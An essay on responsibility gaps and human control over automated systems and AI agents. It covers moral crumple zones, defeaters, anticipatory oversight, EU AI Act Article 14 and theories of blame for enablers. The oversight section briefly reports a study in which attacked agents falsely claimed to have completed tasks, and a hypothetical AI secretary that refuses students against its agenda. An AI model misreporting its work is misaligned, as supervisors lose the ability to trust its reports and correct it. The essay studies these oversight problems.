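An ineffective operator can still protect a company's reputation. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares such operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An operator in a "moral crumple zone" takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's cases include Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the pilots had to take over in confusing conditions. Much of the public criticism concerned their errors rather than the automation that had left them with little practice at flying by hand.

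The idea has since entered discussions of meaningful human control. TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023) announced what the university called the first handbook on the subject.

The Tempe operator fits the description only partly. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She could have watched the road, so she had some control, but Uber had weakened the safeguards against a lapse in attention. Elish's worry is strongest where the operator could have done nothing useful. Adding a person to such a system leaves the control gap open but can make the system look safer, which reduces the pressure to fix it.

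### Giving operators grounds to object

Giving operators evidence that the machine may be wrong can make them more effective. Because users often cannot check a system's output independently, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose building in "defeaters". These are either information that the system is unreliable in this particular case (an undercutting defeater) or independent evidence that its answer is false (a rebutting defeater). Buijsman and Veluwenkamp apply the idea to the Dutch tax agency's risk classification algorithm.

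In *Design for operator contestability* (2025), Veluwenkamp and Buijsman extend this into a duty for designers. Operators who are to answer for a system's decisions must be able to contest them. To do so, they need access to the relevant normative reasons, and the authority and mental capacity to act on what they learn.

Kozlovski discusses a case that shows why access matters. Herbert, an HR executive, rejects April's job application because accredited software recommends doing so. The software is biased against Black women, but Herbert cannot see its reasoning and justifiably believes that it is fair. An undercutting defeater could be evidence that the software had seldom assessed candidates like April. A rebutting defeater could be a second assessment that ranked her near the top, made by people who had not seen the software's recommendation. Herbert would also need the authority and enough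 time to interview her anyway.

Defeaters are harder to use in a moving car, where a warning may arrive too late for the driver to act. They also have to be fairly accurate. If 95 of every 100 warnings were false alarms, operators would probably learn to ignore them and become complacent about the warning system too. And because designers base defeaters on the errors they expect, operators may get no warning of an unexpected one.

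### Oversight before the agent acts

For AI agents that take many small actions, Baum and colleagues propose "anticipatory oversight", which moves much of the operator's work to times when nothing urgent is happening. They build on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervision, in which a supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the machine, intervenes if necessary and learns from the result. People are worst at monitoring, so Baum and colleagues put more weight on planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

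The normative agenda, in which the supervisor sets out her commitments, has four kinds of content. The professor with the AI secretary might fill them in as follows:

- **Purposes:** keep her correspondence moving and protect time for research and supervision.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** never send an unpublished manuscript to anyone outside the project.
- **Considerations:** students depend on her more than journalists do, and their requests often come late.
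- **Escalation triggers:** ask her before refusing a third student in one week.

Oversight then becomes a cycle. In the specification phase, she writes or revises the agenda, perhaps after testing it on simulated messages. In the runtime phase, the agent works within the agenda and returns decisions to her when a trigger applies. In the inspection phase, she reviews what the agent did. If she finds that it refused seven of ten students, she may discover a commitment she had never put into words and add it to the agenda for the following week.

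The operator has to inspect patterns in the agent's decisions, because reading every decision would take too long. If the agent handled 40 items an hour for a 40-hour week, it would make 1,600 decisions, and the operator would need more than 13 hours to spend 30 seconds on each. A table of refusals by type of correspondent would take a minute to read. Baum and colleagues therefore require the underlying system to keep records that a person can use. The system must also represent the agenda as reasons that can have exceptions, rather than as a flat list of rules, and apply the operator's revisions promptly.

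Who could prevent a failure depends on which of the four points it occurs at:

| Failure | Example with the AI secretary | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The professor never mentions her students | The professor |
| Translation | The system turns "favour students" into a rule that covers only messages from university addresses | The provider |
| Compliance | The system has the right rule, but the agent refuses students anyway | The provider |
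| Inspection | The records show the refusals, but nobody reads them | The professor, or the provider if the records are unreadable |

The approach still has some problems of attention. A supervisor who has seen ten harmless weekly reports may stop reading them carefully, and Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the agenda could become a ritual that creates an illusion of control. Escalation triggers work well for email, where a decision can usually wait an hour, but if a car handed decisions back to its driver, the driver would need as much time to take over as before.

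Human oversight also faces a technical obstacle. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which Shapira and colleagues attacked live agents and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Some agents reported completing tasks they had not completed, which would mislead a supervisor who relied on their reports. Baum and colleagues conclude that current systems do not seem to meet their oversight requirements, and that people should postpone using high-risk agents that cannot be overseen in this way.

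### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as software that selects job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
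- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, known as automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or bring it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 requires organisations that use a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence. An employer could not comply simply by giving Herbert a "reject recommendation" button if he could not tell when to press it. But being aware of automation bias does not remove it, just as telling drivers about the car's limits did not prevent the crashes on the test track.

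Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14 and may be necessary for agents, since watching every action would defeat the purpose of using them. They leave open whether an organisation that writes its own agenda might modify a system so substantially that the law would treat the organisation as the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

These obligations do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The Act excludes systems used exclusively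 for military purposes and leaves cars and aircraft largely to separate legislation, so even after 2028 Article 14 will not directly govern targeting software, robotaxis or airliners.

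## Who must close the gap, and who is to blame if they do not?

The European rules on human oversight will cover only some AI systems, and not before the end of 2027. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that there is also a moral duty to prevent or close control gaps, whatever the law requires. They call it the duty of moral control.

The duty to close the gap is a second-order duty, meaning it concerns an agent's ability to carry out its other duties. A surgeon, for example, has a first-order duty to operate carefully and a second-order duty to arrive rested. If she operates after a night without sleep, she breaks the second-order duty even if the patient recovers. The proposal draws on Goodin's idea that an agent with an obligation should make sure it can fulfil it.

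Moral agents have a duty to close their own control gaps. When the agent is a machine, its enablers share the duty. Designers, engineers and manufacturers are responsible for how the machine works, regulators for whether and where people may use it, and local governments for the roads it travels on. In the invented delivery case, the engineers who left wheelchairs out of the robot's categories and the city that licensed the robots would both have had to act differently.

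Veluwenkamp and Hindriks write as though an artificial agent has first-order obligations of its own, but they also hold that only moral agents can bear moral responsibilities. A delivery robot therefore cannot owe anyone a clear ramp. The simplest way to resolve this inconsistency is to say that the delivery company owes it, and that the duty of moral control requires the company to make its robots capable of keeping the ramp clear.

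### From the duty to indirect blame

Enablers who neglect their duty to close a control gap are directly to blame for leaving it open, even if it stays latent. If the gap leads to an accident, they are indirectly to blame for that too, much as a drunk driver is to blame for a crash because he chose to drink before driving. People can be to blame for harm they did not directly cause. For example, if you sabotage someone's car, you may be to blame for their crash.

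Veluwenkamp and Hindriks apply this to an industrial plant where a machine injures a worker because the safety officers and managers never introduced crucial safety measures. The people running the machine contributed to the accident, but they have an excuse because the measures were not their job. Given that excuse, the officers and managers are to blame unless they have an excuse of their own. A self-driving car has no operators, so any blame for its accidents would fall directly on enablers such as negligent engineers.

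The delivery company's engineers might say that wheelchair users never occurred to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), responsibility has a knowledge condition as well as a control condition, and ignorance usually excuses people unless they are to blame for it. One common view traces this blame to an earlier choice, but the engineers may never have made one. In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Rudy criticises this view for understanding control too narrowly and proposes an account based on people's capacities. On this kind of account, the engineers could be to blame because they were able to think of wheelchair users and should have. Cities build kerb ramps largely for people in wheelchairs, so the possibility of meeting one was not obscure.

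Philip Pettit worried that people could use a company to do harm so that nobody has to take the blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that anyone who sets this up on purpose is indirectly to blame for the result. This is convincing, but we may not be able to reach those people. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an AI agent's owner may hide behind anonymous shell companies, or may die while the agent keeps running. An owner in hiding still has the duty to close the agent's control gap, but if the owner is dead, the duty would have to pass to someone else, perhaps the company whose servers run the agent.

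### Are responsibility gaps incoherent?

If enablers are to blame whenever blame is appropriate, there is no need for the idea of a responsibility gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and argue that the idea contradicts itself. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, even though no human being can be blamed for it. Their argument runs as follows:

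1. An artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting.
2. We cannot blame any human being for it.
3. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame.
4. If there is a reason to blame, it is possible to do so.
5. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame.
6. So the first two claims cannot both be true.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because we might be able to blame the artificial agent itself. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept that a company could take the blame if it is a moral agent. The argument therefore needs the further assumption that the artificial agent is only a minimal agent, which is plausible for machines.

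Fitting blame may not always give us a reason to blame. If a stranger on another continent told a small lie in 1950, blame might fit what he did, yet it is hard to see what reason anyone has to blame him now. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could answer that there is a very weak reason, and they say they use "fitting" in a sense that always involves one. A critic who uses the word differently can reject this step of the argument, but the disagreement would be mostly about what "fitting" means.

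The claim that you have a reason to do something only if you can do it is more controversial. It fits many cases, such as a child drowning in a river a thousand miles away, whom you have no reason to pull out because you cannot. But the legal philosopher John Gardner held that a reason "does not evaporate" when it is too late to act on it fully. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, gives the example of a parent who had a reason to take the children to the beach but failed to. The parent now has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to make it up to them or apologise.

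Gardner's view suggests that something may remain when blame is impossible, such as a reason to explain or to compensate. This does not refute the principle, since what remains is a reason to do something that is still possible. A defender of responsibility gaps could say that they were worried about this remaining reason.

A more serious problem is that "can" has two meanings here. People are able to blame the innocent, and after a disaster they often do. If "cannot blame" means that people are unable to blame anyone, the second claim is almost never true. Matthias and Sparrow meant instead that no human being *deserves* the blame. But the principle that a reason implies an ability does not show that somebody deserves blame whenever there is a reason to blame.

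Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could replace the principle with a simpler claim, that blame is fitting only if it has a target who deserves it. If nobody deserves it, blame is not fitting, and the definition contradicts itself after all. This seems a better argument than the original, but it defeats only one definition. *Instrumental Robots* describes the problem as one in which no one seems to be responsible although it seems that someone ought to be. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) describes a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories let us attribute and how much our robust intuitions demand. Such a mismatch is coherent, because an intuition can conflict with a theory even if the intuition is wrong.

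The dispute then depends on whether we should trust those intuitions. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give two reasons to doubt them. The first is that terrible harm can be blameless. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. If she drove responsibly and had the car checked regularly, and nobody could have foreseen the fault, she is not to blame for the damage, and nothing is missing when nobody takes the blame. The second is that people may give up too soon on finding someone to blame. Enablers are easy to overlook because they are usually far from the scene.

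These points explain many apparent gaps, but they don't cover every case. Suppose forty people each make a mistake so small that it deserves only a mild rebuke, and together the mistakes kill someone. There is some blame, but forty mild rebukes seem too little for a death. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mention that one could define responsibility gaps by degree, as cases where the available blame does not match the severity of the event. The incoherence argument does not address this version. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would probably say that the severity of a harm does not determine how much blame it calls for. That is plausible but needs its own argument.

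### What defenders of responsibility gaps fear

Matthias saw no way to use learning machines and still hold people responsible for everything the machines do, because nobody has enough control over them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies his reasoning to AI agents, noting that users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over what an agent does. But blame rarely requires complete control. A man who lets an aggressive dog off its lead cannot predict whom it will bite, but he is to blame if it bites someone. Matthias's argument is stronger where nobody could have foreseen even the general kind of harm, which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call an accident.

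Sparrow would find this answer unsatisfactory in war. When an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have surrendered, telling their families that it was an accident seems inadequate. But he is quick to conclude that the commander is innocent because the commander could not predict the attack. If the commander knew that the aircraft might attack soldiers who had surrendered, sending it was already wrong.

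John Danaher described a "retribution gap" in 2016. People want to punish someone for a serious harm, but when a robot causes it, there may be nobody who deserves punishment. Danaher warned that this desire could lead people to find a scapegoat, and operators with little real control are obvious candidates. Showing that responsibility gaps are incoherent would not reduce this danger, because there is no contradiction in people wanting to punish someone when nobody deserves it.

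*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that "responsibility" covers several things and that AI can threaten each of them.

| Gap | What goes missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | An avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
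| Public accountability | Officials' explanations to the public | A government bases decisions on a private company's software, which outsiders cannot easily examine |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of one's duties, and the ability and motivation to meet them | Engineers consider only the technical benefits of a system |

The incoherence argument applies at most to the culpability gap. A patient who gets no explanation from her doctor is missing something whether or not anyone is to blame. The active responsibility gap is very close to what Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe, because engineers who don't know their duties are likely to leave control gaps open.

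Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject both the fatalism of Matthias and Sparrow and the view that the issue is a false problem. They fear that if designers and operators can regularly avoid blame, they will have less incentive to be careful, and victims will be less likely to be compensated. They do not think machine learning created the culpability gap, because large bureaucracies had the same problem long before. They also doubt that more explainable software or new liability laws would be enough alone. Under liability laws, a company could compensate every victim without explaining why its machines keep hurting people.

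### Too many people to answer for it

Kiener argues, contrary to Matthias, that AI creates an abundance of responsibility. He is concerned with answerability, the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct, rather than with blame. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong.

His main example, borrowed from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. The parents are entitled to ask him what happened and whether he took care. He owes them an answer, even if he can say only that he did his best and could not have prevented the death.

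An autonomous vehicle can have many people in the driver's position. In Kiener's example, Carol has written software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, but Carol and Dan are both answerable for it. Both would still be answerable if testers, regulators and designers were also involved, though someone who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer.

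In another version, Dan's settings cause the crash, but Carol's backup system would have caused it otherwise. Kiener holds that only Dan has to answer for the crash, because the backup played no part. Under the duty of moral control, however, a backup that would have crashed the car is a latent control gap, and Carol may be to blame for leaving it there. Answerability is traced back from a harm to its causes, so it can leave out dangers that have not yet caused harm.

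When many parties are responsible, the problem can also go unfixed. The woman at the kerb ramp might receive explanations from the sensor supplier, the engineers, the delivery company and the city, and still find the robot on the same ramp the next day.

### What victims can make of the harm

People normally adjust their anger as they learn more about the person who harmed them. If a man blocked the ramp, the woman might resent him at first, then forgive him when she heard he had been having a seizure. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024) argues that this adjustment is important to how we make sense of what happens to us, and that AI agents can disrupt it. The woman may not know whether to be angry with the robot, with somebody she has never met, or with nobody. The paper calls the resulting confusion a "secondary hermeneutic harm", meaning it damages a victim's ability to interpret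 the original harm.

A victim may not know whom to blame, whether or not responsibility gaps are real. Even if Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are right that some enabler is to blame, the victim may never find out who it is. An explanation from the people who are answerable would help, which is a good reason to want one even when nobody was at fault.

*Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024) also argues that the debate has focused on the wrong things. People often have limited insight into, and control over, their own behaviour, so these limits are not unique to machines. The paper points instead to a "vulnerability gap": the robot can hurt the woman, but her resentment cannot hurt it or make it want to do better.

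### Replacing the concept

In 2025, Veluwenkamp proposed two separate concepts. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, and a control misalignment is a fault in how control is distributed.

The owner hiding behind shell companies creates an epistemic responsibility gap, because someone is to blame but we cannot tell who. The strike on the school in Minab may be another example, at least until the Pentagon releases its findings. On a natural reading, the delivery company would have a control misalignment if its remote workers could see every blocked ramp but only the engineers, who never watched the cameras, could move the robots. Better records and investigations help to close an epistemic gap, while the remedy for a misalignment is to change who can do what.

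This revision is consistent with the 2024 article, which argued only against gaps in the sense of a real shortfall in responsibility and accepted in a footnote that other conceptions could be useful. An epistemic gap involves no such shortfall, so it is compatible with someone being to blame. But the 2024 article recommended doing without the notion of a responsibility gap, and Veluwenkamp now keeps part of it in a more precise form. That seems an improvement, because investigators often have trouble identifying the culprit, and it does not help them to be told that responsibility gaps do not exist.

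A control misalignment also seems to differ from a control gap. In the example, the engineers could correct the misalignment by rearranging their shifts so that they watched the cameras, but the robots might still block too many ramps. A company could also distribute control sensibly among its staff and still have a machine that nobody has trained to recognise a wheelchair.

### Control gaps without negligence

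In their 2024 article, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks make a stronger claim about enablers than their definition of a control gap supports. They say that if an artificial agent has a control gap, its enablers must have failed in their duty. But they define a control gap by unacceptable risk, and a risk can become unacceptable without anyone being careless.

Suppose the delivery company has repaired its robots, which now block the ramp in only 0.5 per cent of encounters. With 7,300 encounters a year and one injury per 1,000 blockings, it can expect about 0.037 injuries a year, below the limit of 0.05. Then a manufacturer launches a wheelchair with a new coating that absorbs the light from the robots' sensors. Nobody in the industry has seen such a coating, and the company's tests covered every surface a careful engineer would have tried. If one in 50 wheelchair users buys the new chair and the robots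 block all of them, expected injuries rise to about 0.18 a year. The fleet has a control gap again, but it is hard to find anyone who failed in their duty.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could say that the risk was acceptable until someone could have known about the coating. The robots would then have had no control gap on launch day, even though they were stranding people in the road. This fits badly with a definition that concerns the control an agent actually has.

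They could also say that the company failed in its duty by not keeping its robots in the depot, but only if they accept a duty never to use a machine that might have an undiscoverable fault. That duty would rule out nearly all machines, which is the fatalist conclusion they reject. And they cannot easily say that the company had a duty to fix a fault it had no way to discover, since they hold that nobody has a reason to do the impossible.

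Others would find fault in the decision to use the machine at all:

- *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon still meets the control condition for blame, because activating it was a choice. But the driver whose wheel came off also chose to start her car. What she lacked was knowledge of the fault.
- Gong (2025) would assign responsibility to people who voluntarily did something that left the situation uncontrolled and expected to benefit from it. The delivery company fits this description, and it may be fair to make it pay. But a passenger who takes a taxi to save time also gives up control for personal benefit, and we would not blame her if the driver crashed.
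- *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* considers whether using an opaque medical system is a "benighting act", one that culpably reduces a person's own knowledge. It concludes that clinicians who refuse the system are culpably ignorant too, because they are left with human error and bias. If clinicians are culpable whatever they choose, this kind of fault cannot distinguish careful clinicians from careless ones.

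The best response is to accept that some control gaps are nobody's fault. Such gaps may become more common, since van de Poel and Sand observe in *Responsibility beyond Control* that new technology gives people more control over their surroundings but also creates risks they can hardly control. Accepting this would do little to weaken Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's position. They say only that enablers are "in principle" to blame for a control gap, which leaves room for excuses, and the duty to close the gap does not depend on who was at fault for opening it.

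The duty would then apply as soon as the company could reasonably learn about the problem. If it hears on Monday that a robot has stranded someone in one of the new chairs, it should keep its robots off the ramps until it finds a solution. If it leaves them there and one injures someone on Thursday, it is to blame for that injury, though not for the ones before Monday. It still owes an answer, in Kiener's sense, to the people its robots harmed earlier, because it caused those harms and had an obligation to guard against them.

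### When many people share the duty

Enablers who share a duty can each find a reason to leave it to the others. Jiang and Naumov (2025) distinguish two forms of the problem in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*. They count an agent as responsible for a bad outcome only if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever anyone else did. Responsibility is diffuse when more than one agent had such an action, so each can blame the others, and there is a gap when no agent had one.

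One of their examples concerns a prisoner on death row who turns out to be innocent. In many American states, the prisoner escapes execution only if both the clemency board and the governor support the petition. The board decides first, and if it refuses, the governor can no longer save the prisoner. But the board can say that its support would not have guaranteed clemency, because the governor might have refused. By this test, nobody is responsible for the execution.

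Jiang and Naumov (2025) analyse a way out of such cases in *Higher-Order Responsibility*. An agent has second-order responsibility if it could have guaranteed that there would be no gap. The clemency board has this responsibility because, if it had supported the petition, either the prisoner would have lived or the governor would have been responsible for the death. Third-order responsibility is responsibility for a gap in second-order responsibility, and so on.

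They prove that if the harm occurs, at least one of the *n* agents is responsible for it at some order between 1 and *n*. The proof assumes that each agent acts once, in a fixed sequence, knowing what the earlier ones did, and that at least one combination of choices would have avoided the harm.

The proof takes a combination of choices that would have been safe and works backwards through the agents. If only the last agent departs from this combination and the harm occurs, that agent could have prevented the harm and so has first-order responsibility. If the second-to-last agent is the first to depart, then either someone has first-order responsibility, or the second-to-last agent could have ensured that someone did and so has second-order responsibility. The same reasoning applies to each earlier agent in turn.

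Suppose a delivery robot clears a ramp only if three enablers all do their work properly. First a supplier chooses the sensor, then engineers write the software, and then the city provides a map of its ramps.

| What goes wrong | Who is responsible | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Only the city's map is bad | The city | First |
| The sensor is good but the software is bad | The engineers | Second |
| The sensor is bad | The supplier | Third |

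The result depends on who decides last and what they can do. Suppose the delivery company decides last whether to send the robots out. It could always prevent a blockage by keeping them in the depot, so it has first-order responsibility whatever the others did. It shares that responsibility with the city if only the map is bad, and otherwise has it alone. This supports giving one named party the power to stop a launch. In the model, each agent knows what the earlier ones chose, so that party would also need everyone else's test results.

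The theorem does not show that someone is always to blame. It leaves out what the agents knew about the consequences of their choices, so it would also imply that someone is responsible for the blockages that the new wheelchair coating caused. It relies on the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise, which Frankfurt stated in order to reject. The order of responsibility also does not measure how badly someone behaved. The supplier has only third-order responsibility for the bad sensor, but if it knew about the defect and sold the sensor anyway, it may deserve more blame than the engineers or the city.
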